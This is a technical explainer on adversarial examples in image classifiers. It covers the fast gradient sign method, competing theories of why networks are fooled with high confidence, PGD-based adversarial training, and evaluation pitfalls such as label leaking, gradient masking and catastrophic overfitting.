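Take a logistic regression model with 1,000 inputs, whose weights are all either 0.02 or −0.02. The absolute weights add up to 20, so an attack with budget ε moves the score by 20ε. Suppose the model classifies an input correctly with a score of 1, measured towards the correct class.

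| ε | Score after the attack | Probability of the correct class | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | right | 0.73 |
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.62 | right | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | tie | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.27 | wrong | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | −2 | 0.12 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | −4 | 0.02 | wrong | 0.98 |

No input changes by more than 0.25, and each change shifts the score by at most 0.005. The model fails because a thousand of these shifts have the same sign and add up.

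Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the attacker adds or subtracts 0.25 at random for each input, the shift in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.02 × √1000, or about 0.16. Changing the prediction would take a shift of more than six standard deviations. The deliberate shift of 5 is √1000, or about 32, standard deviations.

This square root also appears in general results about linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the random noise needed to change such a classifier's answer is about √n times as long, by the Euclidean norm, as the smallest adversarial perturbation. If an attacker can choose the best perturbation within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, it needs to be only about ten times as long as the smallest one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with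 2,500 inputs in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial kind.

In this example, the method picks the best perturbation even though the linear approximation badly underestimates how much the loss will rise. The approximation at the starting point gives an increase of 1.34 for ε = 0.25, but the loss actually rises by 3.70 because it gets steeper as the score falls.

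### What happens to the confidence

In the table, the model's confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.50 at the decision boundary as ε grows, then rises again as the model predicts the wrong class. At ε = 0.1, its confidence in the wrong answer equals its original confidence in the right one. A system that abstains whenever confidence is below 0.7 would therefore catch an attack with ε = 0.06, which leaves the score at −0.2 and the confidence at 0.55, but would miss the stronger attack with ε = 0.25. For much the same reason, Biggio and colleagues had their attacker use the largest perturbation allowed.

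Deep networks also respond almost linearly over limited ranges of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted an image of the digit 4 by varying amounts along its gradient-sign direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. The logits changed in nearly straight segments, the network misclassified the image over a wide range of ε, and its predictions became extreme as ε grew.

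In a much larger test, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ran the attack on all 6,466 distinct designs in a benchmark of image networks, as reported in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, the networks' average confidence in their correct predictions fell as ε increased, while their average confidence in incorrect predictions first rose and then fell. In the linear example, confidence in an incorrect prediction doesn't fall as ε grows, because the score keeps moving in the same direction. These averages need careful interpretation because a larger ε also changes which images count as errors. Images that a network only just gets wrong join those it already got wrong at smaller values of ε.

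### Does a larger input make the attack stronger?

For a model with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score shifts by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this shift grows with the number of inputs, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. In an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to see can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

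The formula makes the shift grow in proportion to n if m is fixed, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that in practice typical weights are smaller in models with more inputs. Developers usually start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps the outputs of each layer at a steady scale. The typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, and the shift to n/√n = √n. Going from 1,000 inputs to 4,000 in the worked example would raise the shift at ε = 0.25 from 5 to 20 if the weights stayed at 0.02, but only to 10 if they shrank to 0.01. With the smaller weights, the standard deviation of the shift from random signs would stay at about 0.16.

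Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the square-root rule holds for a broad class of deep networks before training, almost regardless of their architecture. To test whether it still holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a convolutional network of similar design at each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became easier to fool, while their accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Because copied pixels add no information to an image, the extra weakness must have come from the networks. Training that strongly penalized large input gradients, or had a similar effect, weakened the dependence on size and eventually removed it. The dimension argument therefore describes ordinarily trained networks well, but large inputs don't make the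 weakness unavoidable.

### The original results

Goodfellow and colleagues reported the following errors and confidences on test images altered by the attack.

| Model | Data | ε | Error | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer softmax classifier | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

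A maxout network trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.94% on unaltered MNIST digits. Under attack, it made somewhat fewer errors than the single-layer classifier, but its confidence in its wrong answers was much higher. Error rate and confidence evidently measure different kinds of damage. The maxout network could well be more dangerous in a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person.

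The ε values for CIFAR-10 and MNIST aren't comparable. Preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the brightness range.

Like the fast gradient sign method, rotating the input vector by a small angle towards the gradient took little computation and reliably produced adversarial examples. This suggests that having the gradient matters more than the choice of formula.

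The paper's best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labels correctly with 57.7% confidence. After the attack, GoogLeNet labels it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look identical. The budget was 0.007 on the scale GoogLeNet uses for pixel values, so every colour value moved by about one step of an 8-bit image, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. That step is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet's scale must be nearly twice as wide. This single photograph was chosen as an illustration and doesn't show how often such a small budget succeeds.

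### How large is a budget of 0.25?

The MNIST budget is much larger. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, or about 64 steps of an 8-bit image, and anyone can see it. Researchers who attack CIFAR-10 usually allow an eighth as much, 8/255 or about 0.03, but even that is often visible. In a survey described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They spotted over 80% of those changed by up to 8/255 but did poorly on the smallest changes. They knew what to look for and had seen examples, so an unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer.

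Goodfellow and colleagues justified the large perturbation budget by arguing that an MNIST pixel records little more than whether ink is present. A black background pixel can rise only to 0.25 and a white stroke can fall only to 0.75, so the digit stays legible. For the same reason, rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification would undo nearly all of the perturbation. The MNIST result therefore shows that a network can be confidently wrong about a digit that people read easily, but not that the change was imperceptible.

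*Evasion Attacks*, a replication by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), gives an idea of how much the budget matters. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and attacked it, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.

| ε | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% |

A perturbation of 0.05, more than ten times the smallest change in pixel value that an image file can store, lowered the network's accuracy by less than four percentage points. In one example, the network recognized a 7 with a confidence of 0.9986, but after a perturbation of 0.15 it classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069. Hummel and colleagues call this confidently wrong, but a system with a confidence cut-off of 0.9 would have rejected the second classification.

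ImageNet classifiers, which take far larger inputs, fail at much smaller budgets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues report error rates of 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest of these is below 0.01 on the MNIST scale. Making the budget 16 times as large added few errors, whereas a linear model would have kept getting worse. Their experiments on the physical world found the same plateau. Accuracy fell to about half its normal level at the smallest budgets, stayed there up to 32, and approached zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognize the pictures either.

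## Why is the network wrong, and why is it confident?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear. Earlier explanations of adversarial examples had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting. Unlike most rival explanations, the linearity argument also offers a reason why networks make these mistakes with high confidence.

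### The linear explanation

Most networks are built from linear or nearly linear parts. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero, is linear on either side of zero, and maxout units also consist of linear pieces. Designers choose such units because they make networks easier to train. Even sigmoid units, which flatten at extreme inputs, usually operate in the middle of their range, where they are almost linear. If the whole network responds almost linearly to small changes in an image, the effects of many tiny changes with the right signs add up, as they do in logistic regression.

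This implies that errors lie in broad regions rather than in the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined. Any perturbation that is large enough and points roughly along the gradient of the loss should cause an error. When Goodfellow and colleagues shifted their image of a 4, the network classified it correctly only in a short stretch around the original, and incorrectly over long unbroken stretches beyond it. The straight segments in their plot of the logits are weaker evidence, because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction and only the length of the segments is informative. The plot also covers only one image.

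The linear view may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A linear classifier learns about the same weights from different samples of the same data. If deep networks resemble that classifier, they should share its weak directions and even its wrong answers. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to two shallow models: a softmax classifier with no hidden layer, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre. On examples that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network 54.3%.

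The maxout network's mistakes therefore look much more like those of a linear model. But 54.3% is also high with nine wrong digits to choose from. Goodfellow and colleagues think the RBF network has a strong linear component, since it matched the softmax classifier's answers 53.6% of the time. The agreement could instead arise because some digits look alike, so that almost any classifier that misreads a 4 will call it a 9. Comparing how often the models agree on ordinary mistakes would help to distinguish these explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues say only that linear behaviour is a major cause of transfer, and that it does not explain all the shared mistakes.

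### Why the mistakes get high probabilities

In a linear model, the same linearity can explain both the mistake and the confidence. The score keeps changing at the same rate beyond the decision boundary, as in the worked example with 1,000 inputs, so confidence rises with distance from the boundary whether or not training data are nearby.

An RBF unit has the form exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where μ is its centre and β sets how quickly the output falls with distance. With β = 1, the output is 0.37 at a distance of 1 from the centre, 0.018 at 2 and practically zero at 5. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST with the fast gradient sign method and ε = 0.25. It got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the maxout network's mistakes. The RBF network's average confidence on unaltered digits was 60.6%.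 Because its confidence in its mistakes averaged only 1.2%, at most 2.4% of them can have had a confidence above 0.5, so a threshold at 0.5 would have caught nearly all of them.

Part of this contrast comes from the output layer. Ten softmax probabilities must sum to one, so the largest is always at least 10%. A confidence of 1.2% is possible only if the network can give every class a low probability at once.

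The units that make the RBF network less confident also make it generalize poorly, because their responses change too much when the input is shifted or otherwise transformed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every one that resisted the perturbations had a high error on its training data.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested models on 10,000 images of random noise, which show no digit. Each pixel was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model made an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

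| Model trained on MNIST | Error on noise images | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate sigmoid output for each class | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | 0% | – |

These inputs are far from any digit. Their Euclidean norm is about 28, the same as that of an all-white image, and about two-thirds of their pixel values fall outside the valid range from 0 to 1. The maxout network's errors were spread unevenly across the digits, with 45.3% classified as 5s and none as 8s. Goodfellow and colleagues could train a maxout network to make no errors on this noise, but a gradient-sign step from a noise image still produced an error.

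### Certainty far from the training data

For ReLU networks, high confidence far from the data is a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, in each of which the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A straight path cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the path eventually stays in one of them. There the logit of class k is

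α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The class with the largest v_k · x leads each of the others by a margin that keeps growing with α, and the softmax turns this into a confidence that approaches 1. The result holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have the same v_k in any region. Temperature scaling can't prevent it, because a larger α makes up for dividing the logits by a constant. For RBF networks, Hein and colleagues proved that every class gets a probability close to 1/K at inputs far enough from all the training points.

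The theorem does not explain adversarial examples. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a maximum. It also applies only in the limit, not to the logits within a small distance of a photograph. The theorem could still hold for a network that classified every photograph correctly under every change of up to 0.03 per pixel. Hein and colleagues call adversarial examples a related but different problem.

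Their experiments support both parts of that description. They scaled up noise images until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 28.1 for one trained on photographs of house numbers. When they moved the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still got a confidence above 95% on each of four datasets. High confidence on noise therefore occurs among valid images too, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

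They then trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images, or on noise images perturbed to raise the network's confidence. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks used many gradient steps, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 for the noise and 0.1 for the photographs.

| Training | Noise | Perturbed noise | Adversarial photographs |
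|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.825 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Low confidence on noise | 0.100 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Low confidence on perturbed noise | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.633 |

Removing the network's overconfidence on noise did not change its confidence on adversarial photographs. Training on perturbed noise lowered that confidence, even though the network had not trained on any adversarial photographs. On MNIST, however, average confidence on adversarial digits fell only from 0.999 to 0.854.

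### How linear are networks near an image?

The linear explanation depends on what a network does between an image and its altered version. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point where a line crosses from one linear region of a network to the next. They found many crossings between an image and its gradient-sign version, whereas the strictest reading of the linear explanation puts both in the same region. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, the gradient-sign direction crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a random direction, though the ratio was 0.99 or less for a quarter of the lines.

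Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized that the explanation could hold without the strict reading, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. This is strong evidence against treating the network as linear near an image. It is weaker evidence against the idea that small changes add up, because the fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient and can succeed when many of them are wrong.

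Over the same distance, inputs to networks trained to resist attacks crossed up to five times fewer linear regions. These networks were more linear than ordinary ones, which conflicts with the theory that too much linearity makes networks vulnerable. The conflict largely disappears if the cause is steepness, because the output of a linear function with a small gradient changes little when its input is perturbed. On this reading, ordinary networks are vulnerable because their scores rise steeply in directions that stay harmful across the whole range of allowed perturbations, even if the slope varies along the way.

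### A boundary that lies too close to the data

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a linear classifier that has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The classifier, a linear SVM, is trained on images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half is random noise and whose right half is black in one class and white in the other. It learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to at least mid-grey, by which point a person would no longer be sure of the class either. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

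They also objected to the dimension argument, because extra pixels raise the score of the unaltered image as well as the shift caused by the perturbation. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side and trained a linear SVM at each size. The Euclidean norm of the perturbation needed to fool the SVM on 99% of the digits grew from 4.6 to 31, but the change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. The convolutional networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did become easier to fool as images grew, so the SVM result does not carry over to all networks.

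Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the observation that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training determines where the decision boundary crosses the sheet, but hardly constrains the boundary's angle in directions where the data barely vary. The boundary can therefore lie almost parallel to the sheet, close to every image. In one of their examples, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but cuts a typical point's distance from the boundary to about a sixth.

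In experiments with linear SVMs, strong regularization prevented this tilt, which appeared when regularization was weak. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the worst adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, at least in linear models. The case for deep networks is more speculative. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier evidence that adversarial examples also exist on the sheet itself, so a boundary lying just off it can't be the whole cause. It proposes that adversarial examples arise because the set of inputs a network treats as one concept has too many dimensions.

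### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

A network may rely on directions in which the data barely vary because they help it classify images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation of each image. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will also use features that are useful but not robust.

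To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
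|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards one fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats. To get 43.7% of the photographs right, the network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs. A tilted boundary could have taught it this only if the tilt was towards a pattern that really does predict the label, rather than a result of overfitting. In that case, the two accounts describe much the same thing.

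Fragile features also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data will learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-class images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cite examples, constructed by another researcher, that don't transfer to other networks and are useless for training a new one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights.

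Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that truly useful features should be enough for learning good general representations.

### Features that share directions

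More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with d units has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Let a_i be the strength of feature i and v_i its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

a_j + Σ a_i(v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

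The network's reading of feature j includes interference from other active features, each of which adds its strength times its overlap with feature j. This interference is usually small because few features are active in any one image, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. For example, a hundred features, each with a strength of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, add 1 to the reading.

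Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack, while adversarial training reduced superposition. For a real image classifier, they could show only that the internal activity of robust versions was easier to break down into separate features, which is an indirect sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

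Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, calculated the best attack on a small linear network from the overlaps between its class directions. Attacks found by gradient steps pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. How often attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on correlations in the training inputs. With uncorrelated inputs, the networks arranged their features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. This makes the linear explanation of transfer more specific by identifying when different networks will learn similar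 weights.

The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. With two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. The two-unit network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% compared with 89.3%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that their measurements concern the output layer and not features recovered from inside the network.

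Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with fragile features. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak ones. But the attack budget was several times the largest value a weak feature could take, which made this outcome likely. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, and that the number of features can grow when a task is simple relative to the network's size.

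### What each account explains

| Observation | Near-linear response | Tilted boundary | Fragile features | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single gradient step often works | Yes | Yes, if the boundary is fairly flat | Not by itself | In toy networks |
| Some linear classifiers have no adversarial examples | No | Yes | Yes, if all useful features are robust | Yes, if features do not overlap |
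| Examples transfer between networks | Yes, through similar weights | Only if the tilts are similar | Yes | Yes, if features have similar arrangements |
| Networks learn from relabelled adversarial images | No | Only if the tilt improves accuracy | Yes | Possibly, but untested |
| Networks are confident about noise | Yes | No | No | No |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Fragile features can determine which directions matter, and a steep, roughly linear response turns small changes in those directions into a large change in the score.

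The explanations differ more on the drawbacks of a remedy. Tanay and Griffin expect proper regularization to remove the worst cases in linear models without reducing accuracy. If fragile features cause the errors, making a network robust may mean discarding information that helps it classify ordinary images. Gorton and Lewis expect that reducing superposition would lower a network's capacity, because superposition lets it represent more features than it has units. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a conflict between robustness and ease of training, and hoped that better optimization methods would make it possible to train less linear models.

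## Is one gradient step a strong enough test?

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and proposed a defence against it in the same paper. They trained networks on adversarial examples with their correct labels, and FGSM then fooled those networks far less often. Tests with stronger attacks later showed that this result was weak evidence of robustness.

### The first adversarial training

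Adversarial training changes the loss that training minimizes. For an input x with label y, the original version replaces J(x, y) with

α J(x, y) + (1 − α) J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)), y).

The weight α balances the unaltered input against the altered one. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.5 throughout because their first guess worked well enough. The perturbations are recomputed during training, so they always target the current version of the network.

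In logistic regression, the attack lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training discourages large weights. L1 weight decay, an older technique, adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. This penalty doesn't depend on how well the model performs, but the penalty from adversarial training fades once the score is high enough to withstand the attack. The difference mattered for maxout networks, which trained well on MNIST adversarial examples with ε = 0.25 but had an error above 5% on their training data with an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer.

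Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network's error on unaltered digits averaged 0.78%, compared with 1.14% for a network of the same size trained normally. A network trained instead on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still got 86.2% of the FGSM examples wrong.

The trained network was still confident in its mistakes, however, with an average confidence of 81.4%. The single-step test also probably missed some errors. FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the trained network 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the trained network itself. An attacker who knows the trained network's weights can use either set of examples, so a good direct attack should fool it at least as often as examples made for another network.

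### Taking more than one step

FGSM tests only one of the altered images the budget allows. Suppose a model has a single input and the budget is 0.1. After a change of δ, the correct class leads its rival by 1 − 60δ + 600δ². The lead falls as δ rises from zero, so FGSM raises the input by the full 0.1. The lead there is 1, the same as at the start, so the model passes the test even though it is wrong at δ = 0.05, where the lead is −0.5.

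Smaller steps would find this error. The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the gradient-sign step with a step size α that is smaller than ε:

x_0 = x, x_{t+1} = clip(x_t + α sign(∇ₓJ(x_t, y))).

The clip function moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. With α = 0.025, the lead in the example is −0.125 after one step and −0.5 after two. The gradient is then zero, so the attack stops.

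*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same update but started from a random point within the budget. This is the usual form of projected gradient descent (PGD); "projected" refers to returning to the allowed region. An evaluator can run it from several starting points and keep the worst result.

PGD can miss errors too, since it follows the gradient to a local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment can't rule out a rare point with a much higher loss.

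### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a problem with two levels:

minimize over the weights the average of [maximize J(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε].

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is training. If the maximum loss for an input is low enough, no permitted perturbation of that input can fool the network. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses whatever loss the attack reaches, which is never higher than the maximum and may be much lower. Training can reduce that loss by making the network robust, or by changing the network so that the attack stops finding the worst perturbations. The second outcome is easier to reach when the attack is weak.

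Mądry and colleagues therefore trained on PGD examples, using seven steps for CIFAR-10. Danskin's theorem supports taking the weight gradient at the perturbation the attack finds, although its conditions don't quite hold for networks with ReLU units and an approximate attack. Small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, while larger ones learned to resist the attack. The table shows the accuracy of their main networks.

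| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Stronger PGD | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the network was trained against a strong attack. The overstatement can be far larger for networks trained on FGSM examples.

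### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples. It then classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 88.7% of FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Because the attack raised the classifier's accuracy, the second figure clearly doesn't measure how vulnerable the classifier is.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and a single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognize the change and infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterated attack, whose perturbations vary more, or a one-step attack that doesn't use the correct label. They also checked the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked 79 labels in 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to have attracted attention.

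Removing the leak did not make one-step training protect well against multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network on adversarial examples made with a single step towards the class it gave the lowest probability. With perturbations limited to 8/255, its accuracy was 74.5% against that attack, but 3.0% when the attack took many steps towards the same class, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%.

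### Gradient masking

An attack can also fail because the network's gradient is useless, even though adversarial examples remain close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. In an early case, the flat sigmoid output of a malware detector stalled an attack by Biggio and colleagues.

A network can easily be made to pass a one-step test without becoming more robust. If its correct class leads every other class by at least 2 in the logits, multiplying all the logits by 100 changes no predictions, so every adversarial example still works. But each wrong class now has a probability of at most e^(−200), which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The error p − y is then exactly zero, and so is the input gradient. FGSM therefore leaves the image unchanged, and the network appears perfectly robust. The same scaling raises its confidence to 1.000 on every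 such image, making any mistakes more dangerous.

Testing a network with examples made for a different one avoids the masked gradient, and single-step attacks work better for this than iterated ones. Kurakin and colleagues took altered images that fooled one Inception network, with each pixel changed by at most 16/255, and gave them to a second network of the same design. Of the FGSM examples, 56% also fooled the second network, compared with 13% of those made by many steps towards the least likely class. Iterated attacks may transfer less well because they fit the weights of the network they target too closely.

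### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step examples can abruptly lose all its robustness to PGD during training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
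|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse during training. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, a network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network seem about twice as robust as before.

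Researchers compared the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. The cosine between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data. FGSM uses the gradient at the image as a guide to the rest of the allowed region, so after the drop it was relying on a poor guide. The cosine also dropped in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

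The remedy of Wong and colleagues, the random start in the table, first adds uniform noise η between −ε and ε to each input value and then takes the gradient step:

δ = clip(η + α sign(∇ₓJ(x + η, y))).

With this change, training took about 12 minutes, compared with 69 for seven-step PGD. An exact solver confirmed the robustness on MNIST, where the networks were small enough to check. With a budget of 0.1, the solver verified 96.8% accuracy for the FGSM-trained network, compared with PGD's estimate of 97.53%, so PGD had missed errors on fewer than one image in a hundred.

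Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every pixel had to change by exactly plus or minus ε. The restriction barely changed accuracy under attack, which was 50.64% with it and 50.48% without it. They argued that the random start helps by shortening the average perturbation, which keeps the linear approximation more accurate. When they stopped training early in both cases, plain FGSM with its step reduced from 8/255 to 7/255 did almost as well as the random start, at 45.35% compared with 45.60%.

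If that is right, the random start should only postpone the problem, and it does. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked for budgets up to 9/255 but left the network with 0% accuracy at 10/255. Longer training can also cause the collapse. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), it happened after about 15,000 batches of images despite the random start. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's fix, GradAlign, penalizes disagreement between nearby gradients. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets but made training about three times slower.

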